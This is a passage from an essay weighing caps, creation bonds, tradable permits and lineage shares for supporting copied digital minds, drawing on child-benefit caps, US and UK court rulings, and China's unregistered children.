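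The costs are also easier to predict. A data centre can quote an hourly price before the copy exists, whereas parents have to guess what a child will need over eighteen years. But copies can lose their jobs too, and probably all at once. If an original that works as a translator makes ten copies and all eleven find work, a better translation program could put them all out of work in the same week, because they have the same skills. The original may have had good evidence that each copy could support itself, as the couple with two salaries did.

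Taxpayers have a stronger objection to supporting copies than to supporting children. A child cannot earn a living now but probably will later, so public money spent on the child is partly an investment. A copy whose work nobody will pay for today may not become more employable with age. An original could also create a thousand claimants before taxpayers could change the rules. Hardin's algebra applies especially strongly to copying, since each copy may cost its creator almost nothing and the creator can make copies as often as it likes.

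The difficulty is in making the creator bear the cost. Imagine an original entitled to 100 units of computing a month. It makes nine copies, and the state refuses to increase the payment. The result depends on who controls the account:

| Arrangement | Original receives | Each copy receives | Original's loss | Copies' combined shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full per-head guarantee | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
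| Cap, with one account shared equally | 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 |
| Cap, with separate accounts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

With separate accounts, the original can make as many copies as it likes and still keep its own 100 units under the cap, while the copies receive no support. Human parents usually cannot separate their finances from a new child's, because the child lives in their home and the law requires them to feed it.

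Under a shared account, each new copy costs the original less than the last. The first copy reduces the original's share from 100 units to 50, and the second reduces it to about 33. The ninth reduces it only from about 11 units to 10, so an original that has already made eight copies has little financial reason not to make another, even though the new mind should have had 100 units. As in Hardin's pasture, most of the loss falls on others, but here they are the copies rather than the taxpayers.

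In a passage from the 1803 edition, which the World Socialist Movement's *Notes on Economic History (12)* reprints, Malthus denied that a man had any right to food if his parents could not provide it and society did not want his labour. But even he assumed that the man had a just claim on his parents. A copy would have no such claim on its creator unless the law gave it one. It could wake on a rented server with a month's electricity paid, while the original kept its savings in an account that the copy remembered opening but could no longer use.

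The premises about choice, responsibility and consent therefore support charging the creator more clearly than they support a cap. Parliament could require an original to share its resources with its copies, or to set aside a creation bond before making them. The same rules could apply to a company. A cap takes nothing from a firm that starts a thousand minds and then abandons them, however large its profits, because the firm is not claiming benefits.

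## The case against a cap: the newcomer did not choose to be created

Even if creators ought to pay for the minds they create, some of them will fail to, and a cap then leaves the newcomer short. Opponents of child limits think this is unjust because the newcomer did nothing to bring it about. Their innocence argument has three premises:

1. A newcomer has no part in the decision to create it.
2. A state should not leave someone worse off because of a decision in which they had no part, unless it has a very good reason and no fairer way to act on it.
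3. A cap leaves a newcomer with less support than others who have the same needs, because of what its creator decided.

The argument applies even if the creator is to blame, so it covers children of reckless parents as much as children of unlucky ones. A mother known as LMN, who went to court over the exceptions to the British limit, said she had never planned to have her children "but that's not their fault", in a statement published by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG).

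Before any state adopted a family cap, American judges had worked out most of this argument in cases about children whose parents were unmarried or had entered the country illegally.

### Children of unmarried parents

English common law treated a child born outside marriage as nobody's child, with no right to inherit. American states softened the rule, but in the 1960s many still gave these children fewer rights than other children.

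In *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), five children sued over the death of their mother, Louise Levy, blaming negligent medical care. Louisiana allowed children to sue for a parent's wrongful death, but its courts excluded children born outside marriage, partly to discourage such births. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this exclusion violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Levy had raised and supported her children, and her marital status had no bearing on what they lost when she died.

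The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co* (1972) concerned a Louisiana man named Stokes, who died of injuries from work. He had four children with his wife, who was in a mental hospital, and two with another woman, one of them born after his death. Louisiana classed the younger two as "other dependents", who could receive compensation only if the first four did not use up the maximum award, and the four received all of it. Stokes could not have prevented this by acknowledging the younger children, because Louisiana law did not let him do so while he was married to someone else, according to Quimbee's study guide *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*.

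The Court ruled for the two children, with only Justice William Rehnquist dissenting. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for seven of the nine justices, accepted that society had long condemned relationships outside marriage. But he wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", and that legal burdens should bear some relation to a person's own responsibility or wrongdoing. He also thought that hardly anyone would avoid an affair because a future child might miss out on workers' compensation. These objections are independent, so the one about responsibility would still stand if a burden on children did change their parents' behaviour.

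*New Jersey Welfare Rights Organization v. Cahill* (1973) applied this reasoning to cash welfare. New Jersey restricted a programme for poor working families to married couples with children of their own or adopted children, saying that it wanted to strengthen family life. In a short unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court held that the programme denied equal protection to children of unmarried parents, who needed the money for their health and well-being as much as other children did. The Constitution did not require New Jersey to create the programme, but once it did, it could not exclude these children.

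### Undocumented children in Texas schools

A 1975 Texas law withheld state money for schooling children who had not entered the United States legally, and let school districts turn them away. The Tyler district charged them $1,000 a year, which few of their families could afford. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down the law five to four.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion accepted that adults who enter the country unlawfully should expect to bear the consequences. But their children could change neither their parents' conduct nor their own legal status, and Brennan thought that imposing the burden of a parent's misconduct on a child went against basic ideas of justice.

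The ruling did not extend this protection to every public benefit. Brennan stressed that education affects a child's whole life more than most government benefits do, and that Texas was denying these children all free schooling. A state defending a family cap could reply that it was withholding one cash increase from a family that still received other help. It could also cite an earlier case in which the Court allowed a state to pay large families less than the state thought they needed.

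### Why judges upheld limits on benefits

Maryland calculated how much each family on Aid to Families with Dependent Children needed, but paid no family more than about $250 a month. Linda Williams and her eight children needed $296.15 by the state's calculation. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), she and another family argued that this ceiling discriminated against children with many brothers and sisters.

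The Supreme Court upheld the ceiling by five votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that economic and social legislation needs only a reasonable basis, even when it concerns the basic needs of poor people. He found that Maryland had one, because the ceiling encouraged parents to work and kept some balance between families on welfare and families living on a low wage. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that treating needy children differently according to family size was too arbitrary and had too little to do with those aims. Maryland's rule was more like Britain's overall benefit cap than a family cap, because it applied regardless of when a child was born, but the decision gave later courts a reason to defer to legislatures on family caps too.

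Families first challenged New Jersey's cap in federal court, where they lost in the Third Circuit's *C.K. v. NJ Dept HHS* (1996). The cap withheld $102 a month for a second child and $64 for a third, but in return it let affected families keep more of their earnings, enough in some cases to leave them better off. In *Sojourner A. v. New Jersey Dept. of Human Services* (2003), the New Jersey Supreme Court cited the federal judges' view that it would be remarkable to treat a state's refusal to subsidise a reproductive choice as a burden on that choice.

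Sojourner A., the mother for whom the 2003 case is named, had her first child in 1994 and then went on welfare. When she became pregnant again in 1996, the state told her that her cash aid would not rise. She became pregnant twice more and had abortions, partly because of money. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped bring the case, said it represented at least 25,000 children, mothers and women who had ended pregnancies because of the cap. Its lawyer, Lenora Lapidus, argued that the cap "unfairly punishes innocent children", according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, NJ Supreme Court to Consider Law Denying Aid*.

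The court unanimously upheld the cap in an opinion by Chief Justice Deborah Poritz, who had been the state's attorney general when it defended the cap in the federal case. According to the court clerk's summary, the judges weighed the right at stake, the extent of the intrusion and the public need for it. They accepted that the cap might influence a mother's decision but held that the decision remained hers. They added that workers do not get an automatic pay rise for a new baby either, and that the state had spent the savings on job training and childcare. The court answered the claim about unequal treatment of children more briefly, saying that the family received more food stamps and health coverage for the new child, who presumably also shared in the household's cash.

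Two mothers and their children brought the British challenge. According to CPAG's *Two child limit challenge*, one mother took epilepsy medication that ruled out the contraceptive pill, and the other had become pregnant while on the pill. Neither was willing to have an abortion. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination in the areas it covers, including family life.

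In *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeal against the limit. The limit affected more women than men and treated children in larger families differently from other children, so the government had to justify both differences. The judges held that it had, and that Parliament was entitled to save money and to restrict how far a family's income rose with each additional child. Courts generally accept such judgments about welfare unless they are manifestly unreasonable.

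The families also compared children with adults. Britain does not stop paying unemployment benefit after the second adult in a household, so they asked why it could stop paying for a third child. The judges rejected the comparison because unemployed adults are entitled to benefits of their own, whereas children are not entitled to Child Tax Credit. The state pays the credit to parents as a single sum and does not assign any of it to a particular child.

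The parallel with *Weber* is also weaker because the court held that the limit was not intended to affect women's reproductive choices, so it did not burden children in order to influence their parents. That answers one objection to the limit, but the child still has a complaint, because having less to live on is just as bad whether the government wanted to save money or prevent the birth.

Three families took complaints about the limit to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2021. Cornwell reports in *Strasbourg Court judgment on Article 14 ECHR and proportionality* that the court unanimously rejected a separate challenge to the overall benefit cap in March 2026.

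### Is withholding an increase a penalty?

The judges in New Jersey saw the cap as a refusal to pay for something, while the families saw it as a punishment. Which view is right depends on the baseline against which one compares the family's income after the birth.

When the lawsuit began, Sojourner A. had two children and received $322 a month in cash. Without the cap she would have received $424. Three baselines give different answers:

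| Compared with | Effect of the cap on her cash aid |
|---|---|
| Her own grant before the second birth | No change |
| A worker whose wage stays the same after a birth | The same treatment |
| Another mother on aid who had both children before applying | $102 a month less |

Defenders of caps rely on the first two comparisons, which concern the mother and are reasonable answers to her complaint that the state interfered with her freedom. They are weaker answers to the child, who had no grant before the birth and made no choice that the state might decline to subsidise. The most natural comparison for the child is with another child who has the same needs. If a mother of one had applied for aid after having another baby, that baby would have raised the household's grant to $424.

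Most of the laws that the Supreme Court struck down would also have survived a test that compared the family's income with what it had before. Louisiana took nothing from Stokes's younger children that they already had, and one of them was born after he died. In *Cahill*, New Jersey did not stop an existing payment to the children of unmarried parents, because the programme had excluded them from the start. If withholding money could never be a penalty, the Court decided these cases wrongly.

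The same payment can look like a penalty or a withheld increase, depending on how the law is worded. Suppose New Jersey had given every mother of two $424 and then deducted $102 if her second child was born while she was on aid. Sojourner A. would still have received $322, but most people would readily have called the deduction a penalty for the birth.

Courts therefore need a different reason to distinguish caps from the earlier laws. One possible reason is that a capped child shares the family's money, whereas Louisiana gave Stokes's younger children nothing. This difference of degree is important, and food stamps and health coverage increase it. But sharing also spreads the loss to the older children, who did not choose the birth either. Sojourner A.'s first child went from living on half of $322 to a third of it.

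Another possibility is that laws about illegitimacy marked some children as inferior, while a cap is only a rule about money. American courts now examine laws based on illegitimacy more strictly than ordinary welfare rules, partly because of that history. The distinction helps explain the rulings, but Powell objected both to the stigma and to burdens unrelated to the responsibility of the person bearing them. A child is no more responsible for being born third than for being born to unmarried parents.

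The innocence argument needs a limit, however. Children do better or worse because of their parents' decisions about work, saving and where to live. A state that removed every such difference would have to give all children the same standard of living. Few opponents of caps want that, and the children of taxpayers, who are equally innocent, would bear part of the cost. The argument is much stronger if it concerns only basic needs. It then requires the state to ensure that every child has enough, however the parents behaved, but allows inequalities above that level. A government could do this with vouchers or direct services, without restoring the full cash increase.

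### What the rulings leave open

A court that upholds a cap decides only that the legislature was allowed to enact it, not that the cap is fair. Chief Justice Warren Burger made this distinction in his *Plyler* dissent. He agreed that it was senseless to deny any child an elementary education, but he did not think the Constitution gave judges the power to correct the mistake.

Lord Reed, who wrote the British judgment, similarly said that whether Parliament had struck the right balance between the families and the wider community was a question of intense political controversy that "cannot be answered by any process of legal reasoning", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court holds ‘two-child’ tax credit limit compatible with ECHR rights*. Parliament repealed the limit less than five years later, and New Jersey repealed its cap in 2020, both without a court having found the rule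 unlawful.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reached a different conclusion from the British judges because it applied a different standard. It monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Britain ratified in 1991. The convention requires governments to protect children from discrimination or punishment based on their parents' status or activities, and to make a child's best interests a primary consideration. In 2016, the committee expressed concern that Britain was cutting child tax credits and other benefits regardless of households' needs. In 2023, it recommended abolishing both the two-child limit and the overall benefit cap.

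The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether the limit broke this convention, because Parliament has never made the convention part of domestic law and the judges held that they therefore could not rule on it. The United States has not ratified it. The committee's recommendations are not legally binding, and the convention is open to interpretation. It gives parents the main responsibility for a child's living conditions, and it makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, which need not outweigh every other. But it also requires governments to provide material help to children in need, and that duty does not depend on how many siblings a child has.

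### Whose children seemed unwelcome

Critics also argue that caps became popular because legislators and voters pictured a particular sort of mother, usually out of work and in the United States usually Black, who had children for the money. They see caps as a judgment about whose children the country could do without.

The typical American family on aid looked little like the stereotype. Ronald Reagan's 1976 presidential campaign drew national attention to a Chicago woman who had defrauded the welfare system, and newspapers called her a "welfare queen". By the mid-1990s, when states were adopting caps, roughly seven in ten families on cash aid had only one or two children. In *Race and Poverty in America* (1996), the political scientist Martin Gilens found that 62 percent of the poor people pictured in American news magazine stories about poverty between 1988 and 1992 were Black, compared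 with 29 percent of poor Americans.

Joe Soss and colleagues compared the welfare rules that states chose after the 1996 reform in *Setting the Terms of Relief* (2001). States where Black families made up more of the welfare rolls were more likely to adopt family caps and strict time limits, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between states. This is stronger evidence than a politician's anecdote, but a comparison of about fifty states cannot show what any legislator was thinking.

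British politicians pointed to unusual families too. In 2013, after a court convicted Mick Philpott of killing six of his children in a house fire, George Osborne said there was a question about taxpayers "subsidising lifestyles like that". Philpott's household had included eleven children. Two years later, Osborne announced a limit that began with the third child. More than half of the families it affected had a parent in work. Machin (2021), in *The two-child limit for benefits in the Supreme Court*, notes concerns that the limit fell disproportionately on women, refugees and families whose religion or culture favours having more children.

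Defenders can reply that the rules did not mention race or religion and applied to every family in the same position. The main sponsor of New Jersey's cap, Wayne Bryant, was a Black Democrat from the Camden area who said welfare dependency was harming families like the ones he represented. It would be unfair to dismiss his reasons because other supporters had worse ones. Bad motives also do not make a rule unjust if there are good reasons for the rule, and the argument about responsibility does not depend on any stereotype.

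The criticism is more damaging when lawmakers rely on a stereotype for their facts. A legislator who believes that most recipients have large families on purpose will underestimate how many families a cap would affect after an accidental pregnancy, a bereavement or a lost job. Evidence of prejudice is therefore a good reason to check whether lawmakers considered the families who would lose money, but it doesn't by itself show whether a cap based on accurate information would be fair.

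### Equal status for copies, and what it leaves undecided

A society deciding what to give copies could easily repeat Louisiana's mistake by supplying originals with computing first and leaving copies whatever remained. Like Stokes's younger children, the copies would be a lower class of dependant, and would receive nothing whenever the originals used all the computing.

If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that a mind's origin does not change its moral status, nobody could defend this arrangement by claiming that copies count for less because of how they were made. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination (ontogeny is how an individual comes into existence and develops), and they point out that most people already accept it about humans. A baby conceived in a laboratory counts as much as any other, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that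 a cloned baby would too. Societies that ranked people by caste or bloodline rejected this principle.

The principle does not cover minds that work differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a procedure that causes a fetus to develop without a brain. The child differs in status from other children because it has no mind, not because of how that happened. Similarly, a copy might have lower status if the original had removed most of the copy's capacity for experience to save computing power. An exact copy would have the same status as the original, even if it were the thousandth copy.

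Equal status does not settle how much computing each mind should receive. Parents owe their own child things that they do not owe an identical child next door, so a society could treat a copy as the original's equal and still ask the original to support it first. Minds may also have different needs. Even where their needs are the same, a society could divide a fixed supply in more than one way.

Imagine ten originals that share 1,000 units of computing a month. Nine make no copies and the tenth makes 90, which brings the population to 100. Every mind needs at least 5 units to keep running.

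| Rule | Each of the nine originals without copies | Each of the 91 minds in the copying lineage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal amount per mind | 10 | 10 |
| Equal amount per lineage | 100 | about 1.1 |
| 5 units per mind, with the rest shared equally between lineages | 55 | about 5.5 |

The nine other originals also have an innocence argument, because giving every mind an equal amount takes away 90 percent of their computing for copying they had no part in. The lineage share protects them but leaves the copies without enough to run. The mixed rule keeps everyone running and puts more of the loss on the copying lineage than on the others, so it fits the limited version of the innocence argument best. It too would fail once the population passed 200, because the minimum alone would then require more than 1,000 units.

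The courts' reasons for upholding caps on families apply less well to copies. A capped child shares the household's cash, but a copy with a separate account may share nothing. The British judges could say that children had no entitlement of their own because the state paid their parents. A copy is mature from the start, so it is more like an unemployed adult, whom the British system pays individually. Lord Reed also thought the limit's democratic credentials "could not be stronger", according to the Law Gazette, because the government had introduced it after a general election. A cap on copies would be much less democratic if copies could not vote. Children cannot vote either, but their parents can, and parents usually care what happens to them. An original, however, might vote for a cap that left its own computing intact.

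However, the claim that a newcomer had no part in its creation is weaker for a copy than for a baby, because the copy may remember deciding to make a copy.

Stereotypes could influence rules for copies as well. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario, one upload in a population wants an enormous clan of copies. Other originals might make a single copy to finish a difficult job or look after a relative. Voters who had heard mostly about the clan might support a cap that left those copies without computing power too.

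But an unusual original matters more to the budget than an unusual parent. A family with eleven children adds little to national spending, and the children may grow up wanting small families. The clan's copies want to copy themselves as much as its founder did, so a lineage that starts as one mind in a million could soon be most of the population. A legislator would be right to plan for this even if it were very rare. It would be fairer to restrict copying by fast-growing lineages, since refusing support to every copy would also punish one that somebody made to care for a relative.

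## The case for regulating copying and supporting every copy

A cap takes effect once the newcomer exists, when it is too late to change the creator's decision. A government could instead decide beforehand who may make a copy and on what terms, and then give every copy that exists the full per-head guarantee. People who favour this approach think much as Mill did about births. They want creators to answer for their choices, but they don't want any newcomer to go without because of them.

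### Babies from a reactor

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think human societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few people would soon bankrupt any welfare system by creating enormous numbers of children they could not support. Before creating a child, prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or the government might allocate reproductive permits by quota.

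The babies in this example are human, so nobody could defend the restriction by claiming that they matter less than other children. The only reason for the restriction is how quickly they arrive. Shulman and Bostrom use the example to test whether a rule for digital minds would be discriminatory. If people would accept a restriction on humans who could reproduce this way, a similar restriction on digital minds may be acceptable too.

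This is partly a prediction about what societies would do, and societies sometimes restrict people unjustly. A society with reactors could also adopt a cap and pay only for each user's first two babies. That would save money, but it would leave the other babies with nobody to feed them. Someone who rejects both the cap and the restriction has to explain how to fund an unlimited number of babies.

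Speed is also why Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net would need such rules "in the short run rather than the very long run". A human population that never stopped growing would also eventually make any guarantee unaffordable, but a government would have time to see whether growth slowed by itself. If a population of uploads can double in hours, the rules need to be in force before the guarantee begins.

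Bostrom and Shulman also want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of how others would treat them or because of how their creators designed them. Officials could then refuse to let a company create a mind that would be miserable, even if the company had set aside plenty of money.

### Bonds, permits and liability

Under a creation bond, an original that wanted to make a copy would first pay a sum to a trustee. If the copy later could not afford its own computing, the trustee would pay for it out of the fund. The size of the bond would depend on how long the copy might need help and on the future price of computing. Suppose a copy costs £1,000 a year to run and the fund earns 4 percent a year above inflation:

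| What the bond has to cover | Sum needed at the start |
|---|---:|
| 18 years at a constant cost, as for a child | about £12,700 |
| No end date, at a constant cost | £25,000 |
| No end date, with the cost falling 10 percent a year | about £7,100 |

The creator might eventually get the money back. If a copy earned enough to post its own bond, the trustee could then release the creator's.

A permit system limits the number of copies, whereas a bond allows any number as long as the creator can pay for each. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children, in a passage reprinted in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006). Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population stable. Certificates would come in units of a tenth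 of a child, and a woman would need ten units for each birth. Women who wanted large families would buy units from those who wanted small ones or none. Boulding admitted that people were only amused by his proposal.

De la Croix and Gosseries turned the idea into an economic model. If a parent has an allowance of *a* children, has *n* children and can trade permits at price *p*, the scheme changes her income by *p*(*a* − *n*). With an allowance of two and a permit price of £1,000, a parent of one child gains £1,000 and a parent of four loses £2,000. The price adjusts until the average number of children equals the allowance.

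Boulding's allowance keeps a human population stable because people die. Copies need not age, so the same method would fail if each new copy received a permit. A thousand minds that each made one copy would become two thousand, and after ten rounds there would be more than a million, all made legally. A government would instead have to cap the total number of permits and issue more only when it could afford to support more minds or when existing minds ended.

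The government could also make originals financially responsible for their copies after creating them, as it does for parents through child support. A parent who lives apart from a child must usually still help pay for its upkeep, and officials can often take the money from the parent's wages. An original would have to support its copy for as long as the copy could not pay for itself. Because originals would pay nothing in advance, even a poor one could make a copy if it expected the copy to earn a living.

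But a copy gains little from a claim against a creator with no money. An original could avoid liability by making one penniless copy and asking it to make a thousand more, and a company could do the same through a subsidiary with no assets. The law would therefore need to let a copy claim against whoever arranged its creation, not only whoever started the program.

### Dividing one entitlement among the copies

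In a related suggestion, Shulman and Bostrom say that a creator might have to share its voting power with its copies. An original that made nine copies would then have a tenth of a vote, as would each copy. Without such a rule, whoever was willing and able to pay for the most copies could decide an election.

A lineage share applies this idea to computing, and it would need a rule for copies of copies. Suppose an original with 100 units of computing a month makes one copy, B, and each takes 50. B then makes nine copies of its own. If the whole lineage divides the entitlement equally, all 11 members receive about 9 units. If each creator shares only its own part, the original keeps 50 units, while B and its nine copies receive 5 each. The second method is closer to Shulman and Bostrom's proposal for votes and protects the original from B's decisions, but it leaves B's copies with less.

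This is closer to a cap than to a bond or permit, because it neither prevents copying nor provides money for the newcomer. The public pays the same amount however large the lineage grows, so the copies have to live on less. Dividing a vote does much less harm than dividing support, because ten copies that vote the same way have as much influence as the original did, and none of them needs a whole vote to survive. But a mind that receives a tenth of the computing it needs may have to run at a tenth of the speed or take turns with the others.

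There are some reasons to treat a lineage of copies as a unit. People remain responsible for what they did years ago, and Bostrom and Shulman note that two copies may be more alike than a person and their much younger self. They suggest that related copies could share some rights and responsibilities, such as those over intellectual property or reputation. But even if copies can sensibly share a patent, each still needs computing, just as identical twins each need food.

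### Freedom to copy, and who could afford it

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that restrictions like these would infringe reproductive liberty if governments applied them to humans. A cap interferes less with the creator, who can still make a copy without public money. A permit system would sometimes stop an original from making a copy it could have supported.

Limits on copying are easier to defend than limits on childbirth. Birth limits are especially objectionable when officials enforce them through sterilisation or abortion, and refusing permission to copy a program involves neither. Bostrom and Shulman argue that reproductive freedom needs adapting for minds with superhuman abilities to reproduce. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires.

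An original may still have serious reasons to want a copy, such as company or help caring for a relative. An original that only wants protection against hardware failure can save itself to a disk without adding a claimant. A government could allow each lineage a few copies with few conditions and regulate further copies strictly. Most originals might never notice the limit, but a clan that wanted to grow indefinitely would reach it within minutes.

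Bonds would also favour the rich. A wealthy original could post a thousand bonds while a poor one could not afford any, and the wealthy original's copies might earn enough to pay for more. But a cap on benefits would restrain rich creators even less, because they claim none.

Tradable permits can also favour the rich, depending on their price. In de la Croix and Gosseries's model, poorer parents normally have more children than richer ones. If permits are cheap, this remains true, so poor parents pay rich ones for permits. If permits are expensive enough, poor parents gain money by selling permits to rich ones, but they have fewer children than the rich.

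In the model, parents choose between having more children and educating each one better. Copies start with the original's education, so this trade-off may not apply to them. Boulding suggested grants for people who deserved to have children but could not afford a permit. A government could also allocate permits by lottery and forbid their sale, but some would then go to originals that did not want a copy.

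A bond may also prove too small. Shulman and Bostrom note that the price of computing has fallen enormously, so officials might accept £7,100, expecting costs to keep falling by 10 percent a year. If costs stayed constant instead, the money would run out in the ninth year. The mistake would affect every copy created under the same forecast, and companies that wanted to make copies cheaply would have good reason to lobby for an optimistic forecast.

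Regulators could reduce this risk by reviewing bonds every year and requiring creators to top them up. Some creators would already be bankrupt when a top-up came due, and the public would have to pay for their copies. A government that promises to support every copy can make such cases rarer but cannot rule them out.

### Inspecting private computers

None of these rules would work if an original could make copies secretly. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need some control over any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. If the estimate of about 10^15 operations per second is right, a single advanced AI chip might be enough to run one. Inspectors might then have to check offices and homes as well as large data centres.

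Few people would welcome an official with full access to their computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, which would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector would protect privacy better than a human one, but the owner would still have to trust that the program on the machine was the published one. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

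Someone could imprison or torture a digital mind inside a private computer without anybody outside knowing, and Bostrom and Shulman think society may need something like child protection services to prevent this. A society with a cap would therefore also have to inspect private computers for abuse, unless it was willing to ignore cruelty. Permits would still make inspections more frequent, because officials would have to look for contented copies as well as abused ones.

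### China's unregistered children

Copies made without permission are the hardest problem. If the government refuses to support such a copy, it brings back the cap in a harsher form. If it supports the copy in full, creators can get public support for extra copies by breaking the law. De la Croix and Gosseries avoid the problem in their model by assuming fines large enough to deter everyone. They say such fines must not affect the children, who are not responsible for the breach.

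China enforced its one-child policy partly by penalizing children born in breach of it. The policy restricted most couples to a single child until the end of 2015, and parents who broke the rules owed a fine called the social maintenance fee. Their children needed a *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to schooling, medical insurance and other services. According to NDTV, parents could not register an additional child unless they paid the fine, which many could not afford.

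China Daily's *Residents without hukou pin hopes on new policy* (2015) described a couple who had separated during the woman's pregnancy. When she tried to register the baby, officials asked for the fee and for medical proof of who the father was. The parents tried to raise 40,000 yuan (about $6,440) on a crowdfunding website. The Diplomat's *China's Hidden Children* (2015) reported that other parents sold their belongings or borrowed from loan sharks, usually hoping to pay before the child reached school age at six. One farmer never managed to pay, and officials registered his children only after he died.

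National law did not require any of this. The 1958 regulations told families to register a baby within a month and set no conditions, as Deng (2015) points out in *全面解决黑户是法治精神的回归*, a commentary whose title calls full registration a return to the rule of law. Yet at least 20 provinces and other regions had rules requiring family-planning documents or recorded cases of officials demanding them. A law that guaranteed computing to every copy could fail in the same way if local officials required a permit before opening an account.

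China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without a hukou, roughly 1 percent of the population. Children born in breach of the one-child policy made up only part of this total, though news reports often linked the figure to the policy. Xinhua's *China working to register 'black' citizens* (2016) lists other groups, such as people without birth certificates, orphans adopted outside the official system and people wrongly recorded as missing or dead. Some parents had avoided registration because they feared punishment, so officials had not turned all of these people away.

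*China's Missing Children* (Vortherms 2018) examined a sample of 2.5 million children from the 2000 census. Children born in violation of the birth rules were less likely to be registered, as the government said. But migration within China was also a major barrier, because local governments controlled registration and migrant mothers often struggled to register their children where they lived. The number of children who lost their registration specifically because of the birth rules remains unknown.

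The government announced a change in December 2015. The following month, the State Council, China's cabinet, banned officials from setting any preconditions for registration, according to the National Health Commission's *State Council urges registration of ‘hukou-less’ citizens* (2016). The State Council (2016) reported that police had registered about 746,000 people by the end of May and had confirmed more than 1.09 million as unregistered. Those registered were about 6 percent of the 2010 estimate.

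The new rule separated the child's entitlement from the parents' offence. China did not abolish the fine until 2021, so for several years it could still punish parents for an unauthorised birth while registering the child. Supporters of regulated copying want the same arrangement. The earlier policy had given parents a reason to hide their children, which left the government with less reliable records of the population it was trying to control.

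A hidden copy could be in a worse position than a hidden child. Most Chinese parents wanted their children to go to school and tried to raise the money. Somebody who made an unlawful copy to do unpaid work might want it to stay hidden. If the law denied support to unlawful copies, or required their deletion, the creator could use that threat to stop the copy from asking for help. Guaranteeing support would give the copy a reason to report its creator.

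### Copies made without permission

If there were only a few unlawful copies, a government could support them and recover the cost from whoever made them. It could also limit the total number of minds by adapting an idea that de la Croix and Gosseries attribute to the sociologist David Heer, who revised Boulding's scheme in 1975. Heer suggested that the government buy one permit on the market for each unlicensed baby. If someone secretly made 100 copies, officials would buy 100 permits and leave them unused, so 100 fewer lawful copies could be made. Ideally the offender would pay for the permits. The purchases would still raise the price for other originals, though, and the method would fail if there were more unlawful copies than permits for sale.

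A determined clan is much harder to deal with. Its founder might accept ruin or imprisonment in exchange for a million copies that share the founder's aims. Bostrom and Shulman note that threats of personal punishment work poorly against minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, and suggest that the law might instead have to target the group's goals or the creators of such minds. For the clan, this could mean giving the unlawful copies enough computing to live on while denying the whole lineage further permits for many years, so that the founder's crime would not help the clan keep growing.

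If someone made copies to gain political power, the government could limit the copies' votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "copies resulting from illegal mass-replication might face measures to limit their political power" compared with similar minds created in another way. They want to reduce the incentive to make such copies and the damage if someone does. They think this is compatible with equal moral status, because there can be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat equals differently.

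The innocence argument applies here too, since the copies would lose political rights because of how someone else had created them. But they would lose less than under a cap, because they would keep the computing they need to live. The greater danger is that a large group with no votes could not defend its support when money later became short, and might end up as the kind of subordinate caste that Bostrom and Shulman want to prevent. Making the lineage share the founder's vote would be safer than giving the copies no vote. It would remove the political reward for mass copying while leaving the copies some say over their own treatment.

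Even so, a million unlawful copies might need more computing than the government had. Officials could then pause the copies, which they cannot do with children, and keep them on disk until more hardware was available. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, and a government could do something similar. A paused copy would not go hungry or grow older, though it might wake to find that its friends had moved on. Officials would need to commit to a restart date and set aside the money for it. Otherwise, the copy might never run again, and pausing it would be little different from killing it.

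## Could support for every copy be paid for?

A government that promises to support every copy, including unlawful ones, cannot fully control how many minds it must pay for. Bostrom and Shulman think a safety net for digital minds would soon need limits on reproduction because copying is so fast. The guarantee fails when the number of minds, multiplied by the amount promised to each, exceeds what the public can supply.

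### How long the money lasts

Suppose there are *N* minds at the start, their number doubles every *d* months, and each is entitled to *e* units of computing a month. A public fund can supply *R* units a month at first, and this amount grows at an annual rate *g*. After *t* months, the guarantee fails if:

*N* · 2^(*t*/*d*) · *e* > *R*(1 + *g*)^(*t*/12)

If 1,000 minds are entitled to one unit each, a fund of a million units that grows 10 percent a year could at first pay everyone a thousand times over. But if the population doubles every month, there will be 1,024,000 minds after ten months, while the fund will have grown to only about 1,083,000 units. The fund will run short a few days later. By the end of the year, the government will owe about 4.1 million units a month and have 1.1 million.

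Being richer or less generous does not help much:

| Change to the example | Time until the fund runs short |
|---|---:|
| None | 10.1 months |
| Fund grows 40 percent a year | 10.4 months |
| Each mind receives half a unit | 11.1 months |
| Fund starts ten times larger | 13.4 months |
| Population doubles every year | 11.6 years |
| Population doubles every ten years | Never |

The last row differs because a fund growing 10 percent a year doubles about every 7.3 years. It can support any population that doubles more slowly, provided it can afford everyone at the start. The fund would have to multiply by 4,096 every year to keep pace with a population that doubles monthly.

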